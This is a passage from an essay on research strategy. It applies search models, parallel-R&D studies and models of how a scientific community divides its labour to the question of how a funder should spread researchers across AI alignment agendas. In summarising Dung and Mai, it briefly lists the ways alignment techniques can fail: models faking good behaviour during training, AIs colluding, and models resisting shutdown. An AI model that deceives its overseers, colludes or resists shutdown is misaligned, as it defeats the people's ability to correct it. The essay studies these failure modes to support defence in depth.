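This depends on the payoffs being different. Weitzman also considered options that all aim at the same prize and either win it or fail. The rule then picks the option with the highest chance of success per unit of cost. This case may be closer to alignment if the prize is a method that works for very capable systems. Suppose the prize is worth 1,000, one agenda has a 30% chance of success and costs 30, and another has a 10% chance and costs 5. The less likely agenda goes first because its chance of success per unit of cost is twice as high. If the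 costs were equal, the likelier one would go first. Likelihood is therefore one consideration among several, as in the view of Peirce's that Nyrup (2017) defends in *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*.

In the first example the funder puts everything into B, although B will probably prove worthless. She has no evidence that it is correct and doesn't need any, because she will move on if it fails. She does need a fair estimate of its chances. If B had less than about a 12% chance of succeeding, its reservation value would fall below 70 and A should go first. Getting the order slightly wrong would do little harm as long as she has time to try both.

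### Research in stages

Weitzman assumed that one payment reveals everything about an option, but research usually goes in stages, and a funder can back out after a disappointing one. John Gittins, a researcher in applied probability, had found a more general rule that covers such cases, and Weitzman's reservation value is a special case of it. In *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) explain an uncertain option's index as the sure payoff that would be equally attractive. The funder always works on the option with the highest index and recalculates that option's index after each stage. The other indices stay the same, since she has learned nothing about those options.

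Suppose the work on B has two stages. A pilot study costs 4, and B has a 40% chance of passing it. If it passes, the main study costs 16 and has a 50% chance of finding the payoff of 240. B's overall chance is still 20% and the full cost is still 20, but the funder pays for the main study only if the pilot succeeds. This raises B's initial index from 140 to 188. A cheap early test that identifies failures can therefore raise an option's rank without making it more likely to work.

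A simpler method is to choose the investigation that would add most, on average, to the best result so far. Scully and Terenin show that this can give the wrong order. In their example, the decision-maker already has a payoff of 10. One option pays 14 with a 50% chance, another pays 18 with a 20% chance, and each costs 1 to open. After that cost, opening the first adds 1 on average and opening the second adds only 0.6. But the second has the higher index, 13 against 12, and starting with it gives an average payoff of 11.4 after costs, against 11.3 for starting with the first. The simpler method doesn't account for being able to open the first option if the second fails.

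### When time runs out

Weitzman pointed out that his rule no longer gives the right order when Pandora may open only some of the boxes. If the funder has time and money for only one of the two options, she should choose A. If she has time for only one round of work but money for both, she can investigate them together for 35 and use the better result:

Both at once: −35 + (0.2 × 240) + (0.8 × 77.5) = 75

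| What the funder can afford | Best plan | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|
| Both options, in two rounds | B, then A if B fails | 78 |
| Both options, in one round | A and B together | 75 |
| One option | A | 62.5 |

She may not know how many rounds she has. Let q be the chance that time runs out after one. Starting with B is then worth 78 − 50q, starting with A is worth 75 − 12.5q, and investigating both at once is worth 75 whatever q is. So she should start with B if q is below 6% and investigate both at once if it is higher. If she can investigate only one at a time, she should switch to starting with A when q passes 8%. A long shot is a good first choice because she can try something else if it fails, and even a small chance of running out of time makes starting with it much less valuable.

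Weitzman mentions a related danger in a footnote. An investigation may cause a catastrophic accident that ends the search and wipes out the rewards. If investigating B carried a 15% risk of this, B's reservation value would fall from 140 to 65, and the funder would investigate A first.

Deadlines can upset the order even more when they differ between options. *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, restated here with convenient numbers. One option costs 0.99 and pays 100 with a 1% chance and otherwise 1, but is available only in the first round. Another costs very slightly less and pays 100 with a 1% chance and otherwise nothing, but remains available for a second round. The second option's reservation value is 1.01 and the first's is 1, so Weitzman's rule starts with the second, and the first expires. That plan is worth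 about 0.01, while starting with the first is worth at least 1. Qin and colleagues give a method that always achieves at least half of the best possible value. They also prove that, even when all options share one deadline, no order fixed in advance can guarantee more than about 78% of what a funder could get by choosing each step based on earlier results.

In alignment, the deadline is roughly when developers begin to depend on systems too capable for people to supervise, and nobody knows when that will be. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported a median date of 2050 from the institute's expert panel, using a demanding definition and assuming that such AI arrives before 2100. Half of the forecast probability falls before a median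 date. If a project takes two or three years, the chance of having time for only one round is probably well above 8% on the Metaculus forecast, and may also be above 8% on the expert panel's.

### Several approaches at once

The economist Richard Nelson studied parallel research at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, found the clearest case for it when the advance is large, when nobody is sure which approach is best, and when prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, retells an example that Nelson published in 1961. The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months, and a 60% chance of revealing a poor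 one, which needs another $100 million and 50 months. The following figures come from those assumptions:

| Plan | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Cost if each month of delay also costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Four at once | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| Up to three in turn | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

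Building two prototypes is faster and cheaper than building one. The second adds $10 million to the cost but raises the chance of finding a good design from 40% to 64%, which saves $12 million on average. If delay costs $1 million a month, three prototypes are best.

The last row is Scherer's addition. He objected that Nelson had compared building several prototypes at once only with building one, not with building them one after another and stopping at the first good design. This sequential plan is the cheapest but the slowest. With these numbers, it is best if a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars. Otherwise, parallel work is best.

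Scherer also modelled research in which each experiment has only a 1% chance of success. Each experiment takes a year and costs $1,000, and a success brings in $25,000 a year. If the researchers have to run every experiment in the first year, the most profitable number is 108, which gives a 66% chance of at least one success. If they can spread the work over four years and stop when something succeeds, they should plan for up to 264, which gives a 93% chance. So a tight deadline makes failure more likely even for a funder who plans optimally for it. Scherer found that funders should generally support more approaches when success is worth more and when any single approach is less likely to succeed. Both conditions seem to hold in alignment.

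*Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (Abernathy and Rosenbloom 1969) notes that, besides guarding against a bad outcome, parallel work can give a manager better information for a decision and keep options open. The American atomic bomb programme is probably the most famous example of parallel work. In 1942 US defence authorities were supporting five methods of producing material for a bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million, and they carried four of them into production. According to Scherer, the ranking of the methods by apparent prospects changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Separation by centrifuge was among the favourites in December 1941, but the authorities cancelled its production plant less than a year later. Gaseous diffusion, another favourite, helped to supply the Hiroshima bomb. If the authorities had backed only the leading method in 1941, they might have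 chosen either one.

This is one wartime project with an enormous budget, so it can't show how often a first ranking is wrong. A funder with 100 researchers is also in a different position, because it can start another approach only by taking people from the existing ones, whereas Nelson assumed that a second prototype would not slow down the first.

### How well the models fit alignment

Weitzman's rule can ignore bad outcomes because the funder sees what an option is worth before she uses it. Suppose A's worse outcome is a disaster with a payoff of −1,000 instead of 55. A's reservation value is still 70, because she would see the disaster coming and not use A. Investigating A on its own is worth (0.5 × 100) − 15 = 35. Now suppose her test misses one disaster in ten, and she uses A whenever it passes. The missed disasters lower her expected payoff by 0.5 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 50, so the value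 of investigating A falls from 35 to −15. In alignment, where researchers have only stand-ins to test on, the rule may still be a reasonable guide to what to study first, but not to what to use.

Someone might also use an option without investigating it. Beyhaghi and Cai discuss models that allow this, where the best order of investigation can change with the results and is hard to compute. In the original example, where A can do no harm, a funder who sees B fail can use A untested for an average payoff of 77.5 instead of spending 15 to investigate it. This raises the value of the search from 78 to 90. If A's worse outcome is the disaster, using it untested loses 450 on average. A company that would suffer only a small part of that loss might still want to use A untested.

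Weitzman also assumed that investigating one option reveals nothing about the others. Alignment agendas are unlikely to be independent, because many share assumptions about how AI systems behave. If two agendas each have a 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 75% if they are independent, but only 50% if they succeed or fail together. Scherer similarly warns that when an organisation runs many parallel projects but favours one broad approach, the extra projects will often duplicate each other's results. Funding ten projects within one agenda therefore gives fewer than ten independent chances of success.

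Shared assumptions can also be useful. Weitzman thought it plausible that, other things being equal, an option should go earlier if its result is informative about the others. Suppose that three agendas, costing 20 each, all assume that methods developed on today's models will carry over to stronger ones, and that this assumption has a 50% chance of being false. Funding all three costs 60. If a study costing 5 could settle the question first, the funder would pay for the agendas only if the assumption held, and would spend 5 + (0.5 × 60) = 35 on average. No study could settle it completely, but even a partial answer might be worth having before committing people to any of the three. Beyhaghi and Cai report that finding a good order is much harder when options are related, and that in one such model no efficient method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of what the best fixed order would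 achieve.

Results may also go out of date. *Pandora's Box Problem With Time Constraints* (2024) gives a general model in which a payoff can shrink between when someone finds it and when she uses it. Findings about today's AI models could lose value as companies replace those models, which would be a reason to favour agendas whose results are likely to last.

Finally, Pandora knows how many boxes there are, whereas alignment researchers don't know how many approaches there are, and the best one may be among Stanford's unconceived alternatives. The funder can partly allow for this by treating the search for new approaches as another option. Suppose that the search costs 2 and that any approach it turned up would have the same cost and prospects as B. With a 50% chance of finding one, the search would have an index of 120 and come after B and before A. With a 10% chance, its index would be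 40 and it would come last. A deadline makes searching less attractive, since the funder would still need time to investigate whatever she found. It is also harder to judge how likely a search is to find anything than to judge the prospects of an existing agenda.

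## Models of how a community should divide its effort

A funder who tries approaches one at a time has to choose an order. If she has 100 researchers, she can run several approaches at once, but she has to decide how many people to put on each. To do that, she needs to know how much one more person would add to each approach. The most promising approach can already have so many people that the next researcher would do more good elsewhere.

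### Kitcher's chemists

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined that an experiment by Lavoisier in 1787 shifted the evidence from 51 to 49 in favour of the phlogiston theory to 51 to 49 in favour of his new chemistry. If every chemist followed the evidence, the whole profession would change sides as soon as the news spread. Kitcher thought that anyone in charge of chemistry would consider this a bad use of chemists and, with the evidence so close, would want some of them working on each theory.

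Kitcher thought a community could reasonably divide its effort even when the evidence strongly favors one theory. By the 1790s Joseph Priestley was probably unreasonable to go on defending phlogiston, but Kitcher thought it did chemistry no harm that Priestley and a few others kept trying. He also preferred a geology in which du Toit went on developing continental drift to one in which everybody had given it up.

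Kitcher's main example is a fable about chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models. They all agree that a single chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so they all use X-rays. Only model-building could have worked, so they never find the structure.

Chemists who all accept one theory can still pursue different ones. Kitcher considered this distinction, citing Laudan, and found that it doesn't fully explain why they would. Someone who wants true beliefs for herself has no obvious reason to work on the theory that is more likely to be false. Her choice begins to make sense only when she considers what her whole community will find out. Kitcher underrates what one person can learn from an unlikely idea, as Marshall and Warren learned from theirs. But the same problem arises when researchers choose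 the most promising approach instead of the one most likely to be correct. If all 100 alignment researchers agree that A is the most promising agenda, and each works on whatever is most promising, nobody will work on B, even if the field would do better with some people on it.

### An example with 100 researchers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Approach A has a 60% chance of working if enough people develop it, and approach B has a 30% chance. With n researchers on A and m on B, the chances of success are:

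A: 0.6 × (1 − e^(−n/20))

B: 0.3 × (1 − e^(−m/20))

Here e is about 2.718, and the bracketed term is the share of an approach's maximum chance of success that it has reached. Twenty researchers bring an approach to 63% of that maximum, forty to 86% and sixty to 95%, so each new researcher adds less than the one before. The approaches succeed or fail independently, so the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − A) × (1 − B).

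The first researcher should go to A, where she adds nearly 3 percentage points to the chance of success, compared with 1.5 on B. Once A has 25 people, its chance of success is 43%, and one more person would add about 0.86 points. The first person on B would give B a 1.5% chance, but that helps only in the 57% of cases where A fails, so she would also add about 0.86 points. A field of up to about 25 researchers should therefore put everyone on A.

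In a larger field, the best split is the one where the next researcher would add the same amount on either approach. This happens when

n − m = 20 × ln 3.5 ≈ 25

where 3.5 is the odds that A can work (0.6 ÷ 0.4) divided by the odds that B can (0.3 ÷ 0.7). The size of the field does not appear in the formula. A gets the first 25 people, and the two approaches then share all later arrivals equally.

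With 100 researchers, the best split is about 63 on A and 37 on B, which gives a 68% chance that at least one approach works. Putting everyone on A gives 60%, and the adviser's proposal of 90 on A gives 64%. The last ten researchers would raise A's chance only from 59.3% to 59.6%, but would give B a chance of about 12% if they worked on it instead.

Putting anywhere between 50 and 80 people on A comes within two percentage points of the best result, so the exact split matters little. This helps because nobody knows the real numbers. Ranking the two approaches wrongly matters much more. If B actually has the 60% chance and A the 30%, the split of 63 to 37 still gives a 65% chance of success, but 90 to 10 gives 46%, and putting everyone on A gives 30%.

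Kitcher used the same kind of curve but assumed, to simplify the algebra, that the two methods could not both succeed. His formula for the best number on the better method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) ÷ 2k

where N is the size of the field, p₁ and p₂ are the full chances of the two methods, and k measures how quickly they respond to extra people. In the invented example k is 1/20, and the formula puts 57 people on A and 43 on B. Dividing the field is worth more on this assumption, because B succeeds only in cases where A fails. The formula also shows what favours a split: a large field, methods that respond quickly, and prospects that are not too far apart.

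### When everyone should work on one approach

These results depend on the assumption that the first few people working on an approach achieve the most. Kitcher also considered methods that hardly progress until they have a critical mass of workers, then advance quickly, and finally level off. He modeled such a method's chance of success as its chance with a full team multiplied by 3s² − 2s³, where s is the share of the necessary team in place. With half the people it needs, a method has half its full-team chance, and with a tenth of them it has about 3% of that chance.

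If A and B each need 40 people, the funder can staff both fully, and the chance that at least one works is 72%. If each needs 100, she should put everyone on A. That gives a 60% chance of success, while the split of 63 to 37 gives only 47% because both teams are too small. In Kitcher's version, too, everyone should join the better method once a method needs the whole field. *The simple economics of research portfolios* allows the same exception: running projects in parallel need not be wasteful unless the gains from scale outweigh the gains from diversity.

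The adviser's case for putting 90 people on A is therefore strongest if A has a high threshold of this kind. An agenda that needs its own large training runs may well have one.

Dividing the field also has no benefit if B fails whenever A does. Suppose there is a 30% chance that both can work, a 30% chance that only A can, and a 40% chance that neither can. If both can work, it makes no difference which one people work on, and if only A can, the work on B is wasted. The best plan is again to put everyone on A, though the loss from splitting is small.

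Partial overlap is more likely. Suppose both approaches depend on one assumption, such as that methods developed on today's models carry over to stronger ones, and this assumption has a 75% chance of being true. If it is true, A has an 80% chance of working and B a 40% chance, so each is as likely to work overall as before. In this case, splitting the field raises the chance of success only from 60% to 63%.

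| Invented assumption | All 100 on A | 90 on A, 10 on B | 63 on A, 37 on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each researcher adds less than the last, and the approaches are independent | 59.6% | 64.1% | 68.2% |
| As in the first row, but the approaches cannot both succeed | 59.6% | 71.1% | 82.7% |
| As in the first row, but both depend on the shared assumption | 59.6% | 61.8% | 63.4% |
| As in the first row, but B can work only if A can | 59.6% | 59.5% | 58.5% |
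| The approaches are independent, but each needs 100 people for its full chance | 60.0% | 58.7% | 46.9% |

The funder should therefore sometimes pass over the second most promising approach for a less promising one that fails independently of the first. Suppose that B can work only if A can, and that a third approach, C, has a 20% full chance, lower than B's, but fails independently of A. With 68 people on A and 32 on C, the chance that at least one approach works is 65%, whereas no division between A and B gives more than 60%.

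### Alignment techniques that fail together

Dung and Mai (2025) asked in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* how far alignment techniques overlap in this way. They start from defence in depth, the practice of using several protections so that safety survives if some fail. If ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together one time in ten billion. If the failures always coincide, all ten will fail together 10% of the time, which is no safer than using one technique.

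They compared seven techniques:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers;
- the same method with ratings from another AI that follows written principles;
- weak-to-strong generalisation;
- debate, in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge;
- representation engineering, which finds and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty;
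- Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict but not act;
- iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AIs and then trains a stronger AI on the result.

For each technique, they asked whether any of seven conditions could defeat it. Developers might be unwilling to accept its expense or the loss in performance. AI capabilities might become extreme or jump suddenly. Models might learn early in training to fake good behaviour, or several AIs might collude. Narrow training on something bad, such as writing insecure code, might make a model misbehave much more broadly. Judging an answer might be no easier than producing one. Finally, a model that behaved well in training might behave dangerously in new situations.

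The techniques that developers could adopt with little sacrifice share most of their weaknesses. In Dung and Mai's table, human feedback is open to five of the seven failures, and AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are open to the same five and to collusion. Combining all three therefore protects against none of those five. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest weaknesses, but adopting them would require a large sacrifice from developers. Debate and representation engineering complement each other. Debate may catch a model that fakes good behaviour, which representation engineering may miss, while representation engineering avoids most of debate's weaknesses. The main remaining gap is dangerous behaviour in new situations, which threatens every technique except Scientist AI.

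Dung and Mai based these judgements on argument rather than measurement, and they call them exploratory. Their table and text also disagree in places. For example, they mark iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion in the table, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. A mark in the table shows only that a technique might fail in some condition, not how likely the condition is or how often the techniques would fail together.

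Still, Dung and Mai's main recommendation agrees with the example of approach C. They argue that research should often favour techniques whose failures differ from those of the leading ones, even over techniques that fail less often. They also want some methods in reserve in case conditions change, for instance if models begin to resist being shut down. On their analysis, a funder who spread her 100 researchers evenly over the three cheap techniques would gain little protection, even though she would seem to have diversified.

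### Where evidence of correctness matters

Kitcher assumed that his chemists could recognise a correct answer when they had one. The invented example rests on the same assumption, so the funder needed only estimates of each approach's chances. Kitcher's model of choosing between theories differs because its goal is for everyone to end up accepting the true one.

In this model, one of two theories is true. The probability is q₁ for the better-supported theory and q₂ for the other. If everyone works on the true theory, the field gains u₁, and if everyone works on the false one, it loses u₁. If the field divides, the true theory has a chance p of overcoming its problems while the false one does not. That settles the dispute and is worth u₂, which is less than u₁. If the dispute stays open, the field gains nothing. Dividing is better when

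p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

Suppose, with invented values, that u₁ is 10, u₂ is 6 and p is 50%. Dividing is then worth 3. If the leading theory has a 60% chance of being true, uniting behind it is worth 2, so the field should divide. If it has a 70% chance, uniting is worth 4, so the field should unite. At 65%, the two options are worth the same.

This supports the colleague who asks whether A is correct, since the case for uniting depends on how much more likely A is than its rival to be true. The case is weaker if uniting behind the wrong theory loses more than uniting behind the right one gains. If the loss were 30 instead of 10, A would need a probability of 82.5% to justify uniting. Kitcher considered only wasted work, but in alignment the loss could include a developer relying on a method that doesn't work. If the funder can prevent that, the loss is much smaller, and she can unite the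 field on weaker evidence.

Kitcher also assumed that a theory which overcomes all its problems must be true, and called this assumption very optimistic. Alignment researchers can test only on stand-ins, so dividing the field would show which approach is correct less reliably than his formula implies.

### Dividing a field without a planner

In most fields, nobody assigns scientists to methods. Kitcher asked what would happen if scientists cared only about winning a prize for the discovery. If a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of the prize, so a scientist compares methods by their chance of success divided by the number of people using them. When the more promising method is crowded, her own chance of the prize is small, which gives her a selfish reason to choose the less promising one.

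In the invented example, prize-seekers would settle at about 72 on A and 28 on B, ignoring the chance that both approaches succeed. That split gives a 68% chance of success, almost as high as the best split. Slightly too many choose A because each newcomer considers his own share of the prize and not how much he reduces everyone else's. Pure truth-seekers who all chose the better method would have a 60% chance.

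Prize-seekers can also get stuck on one approach. Suppose that each approach needs 40 people and that all 100 researchers are on A, where each has a 0.6% chance of the prize. One person who moves to B alone has almost no chance, so nobody moves, although staffing both would be better for the field. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group. If 20 people move to B together, each has a 0.75% chance, which is better than the 0.6% they had on A.

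Science's actual reward system resembles this race. Under the priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets the credit, however close the others were. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens 2003) treats reward systems as ways of allocating effort among research programmes, and argues that the priority rule does this especially well in some situations. The rule makes most sense when a second success adds little, as when two teams find the same structure for a molecule. Alignment may be different, because if Dung and Mai are right about defence in depth, a second working method that fails in different circumstances would be very valuable. Rewarding only the first method gives nobody a reason to look for the second.

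The 2010 chapter *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* describes the coordination that scientists achieve through grants, prizes and prestige as neither planned nor explicit. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, adds that a good division does not depend on this invisible hand alone, because institutions inside and outside science also shape it. In alignment, those institutions include AI companies, whose rewards differ from scientific prizes. Dung and Mai note that human feedback makes models more useful and less likely to insult customers, so companies would want it even if they cared nothing about catastrophes. A company's director can move a large group to a neglected agenda, as Kitcher hoped, but can also move it to whatever work sells.

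### Settling too early

The chemists in Kitcher's model know how good each method is. Real researchers have to learn this, mainly from people who work on each approach, so they get little new evidence about an approach that nobody works on.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes and extends models that the philosopher Kevin Zollman published in 2007 and 2010. In the earlier model, doctors can prescribe a familiar drug that works 50% of the time or a new one that is slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that the new drug is better and prescribes whichever drug she thinks is more effective. After each round, she updates her belief by Bayes' rule, using her own results and those of the doctors she is in contact with. If all the doctors return to the old drug, they learn nothing more about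 the new one, so if the new drug is better, their mistake is permanent.

Zollman modelled groups of three to ten doctors choosing between two drugs. In some groups everyone saw everyone's results, and in others the doctors formed a ring and each saw only her two neighbours' results. He also tried every possible network of six doctors. Well-connected groups agreed sooner, but they more often agreed on the worse drug. When everyone sees the same unlucky run of results, everyone may abandon the better drug. In a ring, only a few doctors abandon it, and the others keep collecting evidence that can later persuade those few to return to it.

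The 2010 version allows for mistaken beliefs about both options. For instance, suppose a scientist expects one method to succeed 25% of the time and another 75%, when the true rates are 80% and 75%. She works on the second method, gets the results she expected, and has no reason to try the first, which is better.

Zollman's historical example is the bacterial theory of ulcers, which Marshall and Warren revived. A 1954 study of more than 1,000 patients had persuaded doctors that bacteria could not live in the stomach, but it used a stain that shows these bacteria poorly. For about twenty years afterward, few people worked on the bacterial theory. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, treated ulcers with antibiotics from 1958, apparently with success, but could not get his results published and was eventually fined. Zollman thought that the theory might have been accepted sooner if the 1954 study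 had been less widely read.

Rosenstock and colleagues tested how much Zollman's result depends on the model's settings. Zollman had given the better option a success rate of 50.1% and the other 50%. They varied the better option's rate from 50.1% to 70%, the group size from 4 to 100, and the number of trials per researcher per round from 1 to 6,000, and ran each combination at least 10,000 times. Sparse communication helped only when there were few researchers, little data in each round, and a very small difference between the options, and otherwise it only slowed the group down.

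The reason is largely statistical. In 1,000 trials of an option that succeeds half the time, the observed success rate is typically off by about 1.6 percentage points. That is sixteen times the difference between 50% and 50.1%, so a researcher learns very little from a single round of results about which option is better. If the better option succeeds 55% of the time, the difference is about three times the typical error, and even a well-connected group is unlikely to be misled for long.

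Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that Zollman's models show something that might happen in a real community, and that this is mostly a reason to investigate further. None of the models in this section measures a real field, and nobody has observed how fast an alignment agenda's chance of success rises as its staff grows, or how often two agendas fail together. Zollman (2025) reports that research in this area finds the relation between network structure and belief "quite complex", with only a few general lessons.

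Alignment may fall within the narrow range where early agreement is dangerous, because the field is small and its results are hard to interpret. But the doctors in Zollman's model get noisy, unbiased results, so any doctor who keeps collecting them will eventually learn the truth, whereas alignment results may be biased. If a test on today's models misleads everyone in the same direction, researchers will need a different test, because seeing fewer of one another's results won't help.

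In these models, a field goes wrong when it stops working on a better approach, whether or not its members believe in the one they have chosen. Zollman's doctors act on their beliefs, so they stop testing a treatment once they believe another is better. But a funder who moves everyone to A because it is the best bet cuts off the evidence about B just as thoroughly, even if the funder tells them all that A may well be wrong. Doubt about A protects the field only if it leads some people to keep working on B.

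### Ways to keep rivals going

Zollman argued that a community needs transient diversity, in which people try different options for long enough to learn about them and then agree. Limiting communication can achieve this, and so can stubbornness. When he gave researchers very strong initial beliefs, well-connected groups did best, because nobody gave up on an option too soon and everyone eventually saw enough evidence to change their minds. When he combined strong beliefs with poor communication, groups often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds.

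Later modellers found that mild confirmation bias, or moderate distrust between two groups, can have a similar effect. These are poor tools for a funder. She could hardly ask scientists to reason badly, and slightly too much bias or distrust splits the community into camps that never agree. Keeping results from colleagues would also slow all the work in which early agreement was never a danger.

Another family of models treats research as a search through a landscape. Michael Weisberg's project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, describes the landscape as a space of research approaches whose scientific payoffs scientists discover only by exploring. In 2009 Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon used such a landscape to compare scientists who follow others with "mavericks", who avoid approaches others have already tried. The mavericks did far better, and a mixture of the two types seemed to work well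 too. In 2015, however, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson argued that Weisberg and Muldoon's conclusions resulted from errors, and that seeking out new approaches need not be the best strategy. So these simulations are weak support for the claim that a field needs mavericks.

In landscape models, unlike the drug models, an approach may be worse than its rivals and still lead to a better one that researchers can't reach directly. A funder would then have reason to support an agenda even after learning that it is inferior. In *Landscapes and Bandits*, Huang argues that one framework can cover both kinds of model. In her version, a group gains most from members with different backgrounds when they all search in the same way. The review *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor* likewise finds that many of the benefits of dividing research come from differences among the researchers.

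The simplest method for a funder is to give a few groups long-term support to work on less favoured approaches and have them publish everything. This needs neither bias nor secrecy. It resembles the strategy of a gambler facing several slot machines, who can do well by mostly playing the one with the best record and occasionally trying the others. Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman argued that scientists left to themselves will explore too little, because each would rather let someone else test the option that looks worse. Where experts disagree about which approaches are promising, a funder could also reject the clearly poor proposals and choose among the rest by lottery.

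All of this is possible even if everyone agrees that A is best. The people on B need not believe in it, but they take a risk for the benefit of the field because they are less likely to make a discovery and get credit for it. If they leave, B may lose its equipment and skills. A funder who wants B to survive may therefore have to offer its researchers longer contracts than researchers on A get.

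## How well experts can judge promise in advance

Models of how to divide a field's researchers among approaches start from each approach's chance of success. A real funder would have to ask experts to estimate those chances before the work began. If the experts cannot tell which of two agendas is more promising, the funder cannot justify moving 90 researchers to either on the basis of promise.

### Feyerabend's objection

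Feyerabend argued that nobody can guarantee an idea's performance in advance, but a funder who only wants good odds can accept that. *Pursuitworthiness in the scheme of futures* (Virmajoki, 2023) presents his more serious objection, taken from a summary by the philosopher Jamie Shaw. Experts have to judge a new idea by their current beliefs, and if the idea succeeds, it may overturn some of the beliefs they judged it by. Galileo's research conflicted with much of what his contemporaries believed, so it would have failed a test of fit with accepted knowledge. Feyerabend concluded that people can tell only afterwards whether an idea deserved the work.

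Alignment research is vulnerable to this problem because the AI systems it studies keep changing. For example, experts might rate an agenda highly because it monitors the reasoning that models write out in words. If developers switch to models that don't write out their reasoning, the experts lose their main reason for that rating.

Virmajoki replies that the objection assumes radical change, which may not come. He also points out that a funder can know an experiment is worth doing without predicting its result. For example, nobody knows whether fusion power will be commercially useful, but people can judge whether an expensive experiment is good enough to find out. The second reply is better because it fits the view of promise as expected gain minus cost, in which a clear failure also counts as a gain.

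He proposes mapping possible futures of science instead of predicting one. Such a map could give a funder a reason to keep some people on B in case A fails, but it would not show whether A is more promising than B.

### Shaw's principle and its limits

Shaw took Feyerabend's worry further. According to Fischer, he defends an "Equivalence Principle", which holds that we can treat all research proposals "as equally viable forerunners of success", so choosing between them would be a matter of taste. But Shaw restricts the principle to what he calls luxury science, meaning research with no external deadline, such as experimental tests of Hawking radiation, the faint radiation that black holes should give off. He excludes urgent science, where a practical or moral need sets the timetable, such as the need for a vaccine against a fast-spreading virus.

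Shaw draws on studies that compare reviewers' scores with later measures of success, such as citations or use in policy. He reads them as showing that reviewers can predict success to some degree for up to about five years, but not beyond.

Fischer doubts that luxury science is free of deadlines. Researchers leave projects that take too long to produce results, and the knowledge those projects would have produced may never arrive. Particle physicists worry that if no machine follows the Large Hadron Collider, young physicists will have nothing to train on. Fischer therefore expects foundational research to need criteria for choosing projects too. He is right, but this doesn't show that the field has good criteria. His explanation of why foundational research is harder to predict is more useful. When people can state clearly what they need, they can define a project and check it step by step,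 whatever the deadline.

Alignment is urgent by Shaw's definition because its timetable depends on how quickly more capable AI is developed. Its result on Fischer's test is mixed. Researchers who want models to follow instructions more reliably can say what they need and measure it, but those who want to prevent takeover by systems that do not yet exist can check much less of their work along the way. Metaculus's forecast date for the first general AI system is also about six years away, slightly beyond the period for which Shaw thinks reviewers are useful.

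In *The high priests of science are holding it hostage*, written for a general audience, Shaw argues for a radically egalitarian funding system that would spread money more widely among scientists. If the Equivalence Principle held for long-range alignment work, this would be the natural policy there too, and nobody could defend concentrating research on one approach on the grounds that it is the most promising.

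### What grant reviewers can predict

The largest body of evidence comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research. Panels of scientists score each application, and the agency turns the scores into percentiles, where 0 is the best. It then generally funds applications in order until the money runs out.

A 2015 analysis covered more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. It compared grants that the same panel had scored in the same year, and controlled for each applicant's earlier publications and grants, career stage and institution. A score about ten points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents. The gap was widest among the most-cited 0.1% of papers, where it was 22%. So the reviewers apparently saw something in the proposals that the applicants' records did not show.

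Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, re-analysed the same data in 2016 and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Among these, scores accounted for only about 1% of the variation in productivity. Grants scored 2 or better earned more citations than the rest, but among the rest, citations hardly varied with score. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations.

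They also tested how well the scores separated grants with above-median citations from the rest. If someone picked one grant from each group at random, the more-cited grant would have the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The two analyses are compatible. In the data that Fang and colleagues used, a score ten points higher went with roughly 100 fewer citations on average, but in the full set of grants the typical spread around the average was more than 570 citations. A tendency this weak can help an agency that makes thousands of grants a year, but it is worth little to a funder choosing one agenda for 90 people, because she makes the choice only once.

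Both analyses cover only funded grants, so they cannot show what the rejected applications would have achieved. Scores also look less informative when everyone in the sample has a good one. Fang and colleagues accept that panels can tell sound applications from seriously flawed ones. They suggest that reviewers could identify the top 20% and then choose among them at random or according to the agency's priorities. They note that New Zealand's Health Research Council had already begun awarding some grants by lottery. Their data support the proposal only indirectly, since they did not compare a lottery's results with a panel's.

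All these figures concern citations, publications and patents, which are not what a funder of alignment research wants. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, noted that nobody had yet demonstrated that NIH review predicts success, and asked whether comparing scores with publication data was a sound way to test this. Citations measure how much other researchers use a piece of work, and work can be influential even when it is misleading, as was the 1954 study that misled doctors about ulcers.

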